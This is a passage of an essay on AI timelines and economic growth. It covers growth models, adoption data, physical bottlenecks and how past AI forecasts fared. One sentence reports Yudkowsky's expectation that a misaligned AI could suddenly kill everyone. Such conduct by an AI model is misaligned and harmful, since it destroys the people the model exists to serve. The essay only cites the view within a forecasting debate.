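| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |

A gain of 78 per cent is equal to 29 years of growth at 2 per cent. If it came within three years, it would easily meet the economic test for singularity-grade change, but spread over twenty years it would add only about 3 percentage points to annual growth. Much therefore depends on how quickly workers can move into other occupations. A displaced lawyer can't start work as an electrician next month and may never become a good one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem in its model, where workers displaced by AI have to search for jobs in other occupations. In the most modest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

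The results also depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, free cognitive work would more than triple output even if nobody changed jobs, and if σ is 1, the gain would be infinite.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the coming decades, using estimates of how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. They found that American private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks. Growth has come mainly from using machines for more kinds of work, which is a good reason to expect more growth from broad capabilities than from narrow ones. But they got their history of automation by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation really went half as fast as ChatGPT's answers implied, the minimum by which machines' productivity growth exceeded people's would fall from 3.6 percentage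 points a year to 0.1.

In their first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent in 2040. It becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people, and must pass 14 per cent some time after 2040 to get there. This simulation starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual American rate, so the real economy is already behind it. But even a model built to show how weak links slow growth allows for singularity-grade change around the end of the foreseeable future.

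Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that little in this model is specific to AI. It doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than everything else improves. Companies in the model also can't aim their research at bottlenecks, although that is where a new machine would earn the most. Coey suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers would grow with investment and relieve the shortage of human labour. He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modelling them.

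Companies had the same incentive to remove bottlenecks in the ages of electricity and computers, and growth stayed near 2 per cent. The point about digital workers is stronger because no earlier machine could take over most of the jobs that people moved into, but it applies only if AI becomes broadly capable enough to do those jobs well. Much of this dispute is therefore about AI more than economics. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario Jones had presented, largely because its author expects automation to happen sooner.

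*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent that people spend on oversight would hold back a singularity. Growth could not be infinite, but output could still rise a hundredfold if everyone moved into oversight. Even at 30 per cent growth a year, that would take more than 17 years. The harder problem is getting the human share down to 1 per cent. A computer can check a finished mathematical proof, but no such check exists for a legal settlement or a treatment plan. A patient may also want a doctor to take responsibility even when the AI is usually right.

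Weak links offer much less protection against harm. Jones notes that they may even speed up the risks, because someone who wants to cause damage only has to break one link. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by copying itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each person. Yudkowsky expects growth of about 5 per cent a year until a misaligned AI suddenly kills everyone. Even if he is wrong, slow economic growth would not show that AI was safe.

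### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument for slow change is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in methods can take decades to transform the economy. They call this the most likely outcome but give no probability, and they don't try to predict what comes after it.

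In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) change their emphasis. They call advanced AI a transformative technology, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit the effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the wish to keep existing institutions as they are.

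Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics reply that AI may find drugs faster but that clinical trials will still take years because of safety and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but think the sceptics should also ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. This makes their forecast less fixed than it was in 2025, because they now think the speed of change depends partly on what governments and institutions decide to do.

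*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal" is the wrong word for the change Narayanan describes. It reads him as expecting a gradual path over the next few decades to systems that could replace people in much of what they do. When machines replaced muscles, the post argues, people moved to work that used their brains, but it isn't clear what they would move to when machines replace brains as well. This is a good objection to comparing AI with electricity, but it doesn't show that the change would be fast. A transformation spread evenly over several decades might never pack decades of progress into a few years.

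Adoption may also take less time than it used to. A factory that switched to electricity had to buy motors and rearrange its floor, but a firm can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. New companies built around AI could also take customers from old ones that are slow to reorganise, as online shops did. Institutions can also act quickly when enough is at stake. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines less than a year after scientists identified the virus. But an emergency that everyone recognises is unusual, and Kapoor and colleagues mention continued resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

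A deeper disagreement is over whether AI can learn practical work without doing it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses what would follow if human-level AI couldn't be developed "in an ivory tower". If a model can learn to manage a building site only from years of experience on building sites, its broad capabilities can't get far ahead of its adoption. But a company could train it in secret and release it to everyone at once if text, video and simulation are enough to teach it the job.

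The evidence on open-ended work is mixed but mostly supports the slower view. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them, so one accepted paper is weak evidence that AI can do good research independently.

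### A famous theorem and flat profits

Events in late 2026 show how uneven AI's effects are. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, Understanding AI reported that month. The 1859 hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, another well-known problem in number theory. A mathematician had guided a team of AI agents to the proof, according to Radar Digital.

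These results refute the idea that AI can only rearrange what people already know. Generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the ability to reason at length is no longer an obvious weak link. But mathematics is nearly ideal for AI, because it needs no laboratory, a computer can check proofs with certainty, and failed attempts harm nobody. The proof also changes little outside mathematics, because researchers had long been working out what would follow if the hypothesis were true. It shows how far narrow capabilities have come and makes similar success more likely in other fields where answers are easy to check, but it is much weaker evidence about nursing or construction.

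Figures from businesses look very different. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey data that Fortune reported in December, though more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. In McKinsey's August survey, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year.

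All of these measures are imprecise. The Census figure counts a plumber who uses a chatbot to write letters the same as a bank that has rebuilt a department around AI. The McKinsey share could stay flat even if AI's effect grew at the companies where it already had one. Real gains may also not show up in profits, since firms that all cut their costs may have to pass the savings on to customers. The surveys cover past use, so they include almost nothing about the models released in the autumn.

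Even technologies that later matter a great deal normally start slowly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve", which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed in 2021. Firms first spend heavily on reorganising and training, which official statistics mostly don't count as investment, and measured gains come only later. One would therefore expect weak productivity figures today whether AI's effects will remain modest or eventually become much larger. Such figures are strong evidence only against the claim that change on the scale of a singularity has already reached the economy.

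### Robots, laboratories and power

The third claim requires change in the physical world, where AI has the shortest record. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which draws on work by the economist Jakub Growiec, argues that once human thinking is no longer essential to production, growth will probably accelerate but physical capital will become the new bottleneck. There would be too few machines, buildings and materials to carry out all the available plans.

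Robots would have to do most manual work, including jobs in unfamiliar and untidy places. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some of this work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In their model, if machines can never do 5 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at half a per cent a year. That result describes the very long run, but for the next few decades, how much output rises before the last tasks become a constraint matters more. The table above suggests that it could rise a great deal.

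To keep up with AI, laboratories would have to run far more experiments, and some experiments would have to become faster. Suppose clinical trials always take eight years, and between 2030 and 2032 AI designs as many good drugs as researchers would otherwise have found in thirty years. If hospitals could test all of them at once, patients would get thirty years of new drugs between 2038 and 2040. The trials would delay the change without making it any less sudden. But if hospitals could test drugs at only twice the present rate, they would need about fifteen years to get through the same trials. Delays also add up when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Five such trials in a row would take forty years, however capable the AI that planned them, unless accurate simulations could replace some of them. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI with superhuman abilities in every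 field might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

Energy would be a serious problem for the fastest forecasts but a smaller one for the minimum claim. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year would be almost 14 times as large after ten years. Even if it used 10 per cent less energy per unit of output each year, it would need nearly five times as much energy as now. An economy that grew by half in three years and used 5 per cent less energy per unit of output each year would need only about 29 per cent more energy. That is still a lot of supply to build in three years, and local people may oppose it. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over the past three years came to $85 billion.

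All of this could happen within the foreseeable future, but not very soon. Suppose that by 2035 there were a million robots able to do most manual jobs, and that factories doubled their number every year. There would be about a billion by 2045, still less than a third of the number of human workers. Nearly all of their effect on the economy would come in the last three or four years of that decade, because before then there would be too few of them to transform it. If the first capable robots arrived ten years later, or their number doubled every two years, the change would come in the mid-2050s, at the end of the period in question.

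## How past forecasts fared and what forecasters expect now

AI researchers began attaching dates to their predictions in the 1950s, so some are old enough to check. The early dates were far too soon. In the past few years, most forecasters have expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, but they have not underestimated AI's effect on the economy.

### The famous dates

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra about sixty years old, in 1996. Both took nearly four times as long as predicted. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which they still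 cannot. Good, writing at about the same time, thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. No such intelligence existed in 2023. GPT-4, released that year, could reproduce more facts than any one person but could usually finish only programming jobs that take people a few minutes. A defender could answer that Vinge predicted only the means, and that the chips and methods of 2023 may turn out to have been enough. This makes the forecast hard to score. His outer limit of 2030 is clearer, but it is still four years away.

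Kurzweil has said since 1999 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with hidden people and machines and try to tell them apart. He bet $20,000 on it in 2002 against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that require two-hour interviews. Language models have already passed five-minute versions, so his date looks much more plausible than it did when he chose it, but the bet is still open. He predicts the singularity for 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created in a year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence was in 2005. That is 19 years away, and nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence that could test the prediction. His short-range record is mixed. He was right that portable computers and wireless connections would arrive by 2009, but wrong that most people would be dictating instead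 of typing.

Company heads still tend to name dates that are too early. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions by September and counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about the end of radiologists and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five prominent predictions are hardly a fair sample, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was wrong mostly about timing. He expected AI to write 90 per cent of code by 2025, and by May 2026 Claude was writing nearly that share at his own company.

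### Errors in the other direction

In 1997 an astrophysicist told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, but a computer did so nineteen years later.

More careful forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute human-level AI would need, mainly by comparison with the brain, and how quickly companies were getting it. The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of Cotra's assumptions held up but that the date now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was clearly too low. It had efficiency doubling every two to three years, whereas most later estimates have it at least tripling every year.

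The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the best test so far, a tournament held in 2022. In it, 169 people made forecasts on 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. Some of the participants were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and the rest were superforecasters, who have the best records in earlier forecasting contests. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened.

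| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four questions all concern one kind of AI, and most of the error comes from a single surprise, which was how much language models improved with scale. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did, and experts expected 60 times as much. The forecasters underestimated software and overestimated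 equipment that somebody has to build and pay for, and a singularity would need both.

Forecasts made since then have also mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel, LEAP, of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's late 2025 survey, in which the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score within weeks. A reader pointed out that the jump was smaller than it sounds, because the score meant solving five problems out of fifteen and earlier models had between them solved three.

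Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd cites an AI solution to one of them that OpenAI published in September 2026, and Understanding AI reported the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November.

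Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has argued since early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. By his own account, he got two formal forecasting questions wrong, both because he expected slower progress than occurred. He thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

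Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were roughly right on most benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in scores. Todd gives a similar reason for his own errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between it and the earlier, slower trend.

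### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed dated forecast of recent years, is a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, that automates its programming in 2026 and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. When the group began writing, this timing roughly matched the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, as Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year, but their medians were later. A forecaster's most likely year can be much earlier than their median. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, and each later year a little less than the one before, may have a median in the 2030s.

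Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation has graded the scenario by comparing the pace of events with the pace in the story. At a pace of 75 per cent, something the story places twelve months after publication takes sixteen. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace at about 65 per cent, and by August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent. The story was right that 2026 would be the year of automated coding, and nearly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. It was wrong that China's government would have merged the country's AI projects by now, and the group thinks the companies are less secure than the story describes. The story also underestimated revenue. It has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. The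 group is grading its own scenario, and in August it dropped some older predictions from the calculation.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's view sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up the story doesn't reach until five months later. In August, AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures on which events were furthest behind the story. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the group's model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Either the model or the rough measurement could be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall multiple as low as 1.3. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's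 acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.

Naam thinks the scenario is far ahead of reality. Its chart shows AI completing, by late 2026, software tasks that take people months. He estimates that on real research tasks, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on those that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the scenario's figure is more than a hundred times too high. Part of the gap arises because the chart measures task length as METR does, and a specialist may be up to ten times as quick as the people METR timed. Adjusting for this still leaves a gap of tenfold or more. If the length of task AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, AI would close a hundredfold gap in about two years, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

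Both readings could be correct, because AI that can be trusted only with short tasks may still speed up a laboratory considerably if it does an enormous number of them. METR's figure concerns how much AI helps researchers now, while Naam's concerns how close it is to replacing them. The story's predictions for 2027 depend on AI replacing researchers, so Naam's evidence is more relevant to whether they will come true.

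The group's own forecasts have moved later and then earlier. Lifland's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work was 2031 when the scenario came out, 2033 by July 2025 and 2035 by November. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would sooner keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as an AI that, working alone, a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

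Forecasters should update on new evidence, but medians that move by several years within months are too imprecise to plan around. Even people who share the group's worries disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting.

### What larger groups expect

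Larger and more varied groups expect much slower change. The figures below for experts and superforecasters come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey of the LEAP panel in April and May. The figures for economists come from a separate survey.

| Who answered | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Year that most panellists will agree AGI exists, if they do before 2100 | Median 2050; 25% chance by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
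| Superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |
| AI experts | AI's impact by 2040 at least matches that of agriculture | 35% on average |
| Superforecasters | The same | 31.5% on average |
| Economists | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 14% |
| Economists | Yearly economic growth if AI progress is rapid | About 4% |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the years in the table apply only if they do. Multiplying that 80 per cent by the table's probabilities gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. Even allowing for the differences between the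 definitions, these estimates are far lower than a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028.

Expectations are nevertheless rising. The agriculture question rates technological importance on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating experts expected for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel was again too cautious in the short run. The median expert expected the best time horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed.

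The economists' forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* bear most directly on whether change could reach the scale of a singularity. They gave a 47 per cent chance to moderate progress by 2030, in which AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories, and 14 per cent to rapid progress, in which it surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even with rapid progress, they expected the economy to grow by only about 4 per cent a year, a rate at which it would take about ten years to grow by half. They disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how capable AI would become, so better evidence about AI's capabilities alone would not resolve their disagreement.

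There is less evidence on an intelligence explosion. Surveys between 2016 and 2023 asked conference authors about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Each time, roughly half gave the argument about even odds or better of being broadly correct. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a more careful but small pilot, in which eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters forecast how much progress would speed up if AI reached particular results on tests of research ability.

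### How the question and the sample shape the answer

Small changes in a question's wording can move the median forecast by decades. In late 2023 a research team asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median was 2047, thirteen years sooner than in a similar survey a year before. When the team asked about every *occupation* instead, the median was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap may arise because the question about tasks makes people think of software, while the one about occupations makes them think of nurses and judges. Quoting only one of the dates can make the same researchers look like believers or sceptics.

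People may give grander answers when the scale runs up to the rise of humans than when a question about GDP growth reminds them of a century and a half of growth at about 2 per cent. This could partly explain why the panel gives a third of its probability to an impact at least as great as agriculture's, while economists expect 4 per cent growth in the fastest scenario they considered. The groups also contain different people, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the wording.

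The LEAP panel's organisers misinterpreted the answers to one question in their first report. They had asked panellists to predict how their fellow members would later judge the pace of AI progress, but treated the answers as probabilities of the progress itself. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and so answer 20 per cent. After readers noticed the error, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

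Who answers a survey can distort its results as much as how the questions are worded. Suppose one in ten AI researchers expects an intelligence explosion, and half of that group answer a survey about it but only a tenth of the others do. Then 36 per cent of the answers will come from researchers who expect one. The conference surveys are open to this bias because most of the people invited don't reply. A panel that asks for forecasts every month for three years also appeals most to people who already find the subject important, although its organisers can take that into account when they recruit.

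The bias is probably strongest among specialists in AI forecasting, since few people who think AI will be an ordinary technology spend their careers predicting when it will arrive. Their circle is also small, and Mother Jones reports that Cotra and Paul Christiano, who were among the most alarmed after METR's report, are married to each other. It adds that most people in that community still expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Superforecasters may lean the other way. They earned their reputations largely on geopolitics, where the safest prediction is usually that little will change, and in the 2022 tournament they expected slower AI progress than the other group did.

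### Do failed predictions make the next one unlikely?

Forecasts of human-level AI have failed for decades, and the people who make them now sound as confident as Herbert Simon did. Those failures are evidence against current forecasts, mainly because of the time that has passed. But until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must be wrong, whether the arrival is one year away or a thousand.

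Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much that time should count. If something has failed to happen for n years, the rule puts the chance that it also fails to happen in the next m years at

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

AI became a named field in 1956, so n is 70. For the next 25 years the formula gives a 71/96, or 74 per cent, chance of continued failure, which leaves a 26 per cent chance of human-level AI by about 2051. Someone who started out more doubtful, as if they had already seen another hundred years of failure, would get a 13 per cent chance of human-level AI by then. The rule uses no information about computers, and human-level AI would not guarantee a singularity. But the rule does show that the record of failure is a much better reason to doubt any particular year than to dismiss the next few decades.

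People who expect rapid change reply that they no longer have to guess, because they can measure the trends and the mechanism. This is only partly new, since Simon and Newell also reasoned from working programs that proved theorems. But they lacked a long series of measurements, so it was hard to discover which of their assumptions was wrong. Cotra's forecast was also wrong, but other people could find the faulty input and replace it.

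The measurements still leave a wide range of dates. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead published a simple model of when the automated coder will arrive, based on how many times as fast AI makes a company's programmers. The model subtracts one from that number and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were already twice as fast, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that the automated coder arrives when programmers are 20 times as fast. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of about May 2028. If the remainder doubles every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date is late 2027. If programmers were only 1.04 times as fast in August, which Kokotajlo considers about the lowest possible figure, the date is spring 2030.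 The estimates also rely heavily on employees' reports of their own productivity, which people judge badly.

Accuracy on short-term questions does not show whose forecasts of an intelligence explosion to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended existing trends. Underestimates of AI mostly came from people who expected a trend to slow down when it continued or steepened. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI is about to stall, but an intelligence explosion would be a break from the trend, and nobody has a record of predicting such breaks. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects very rapid progress without an explosion, but admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could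 be the next to do so.
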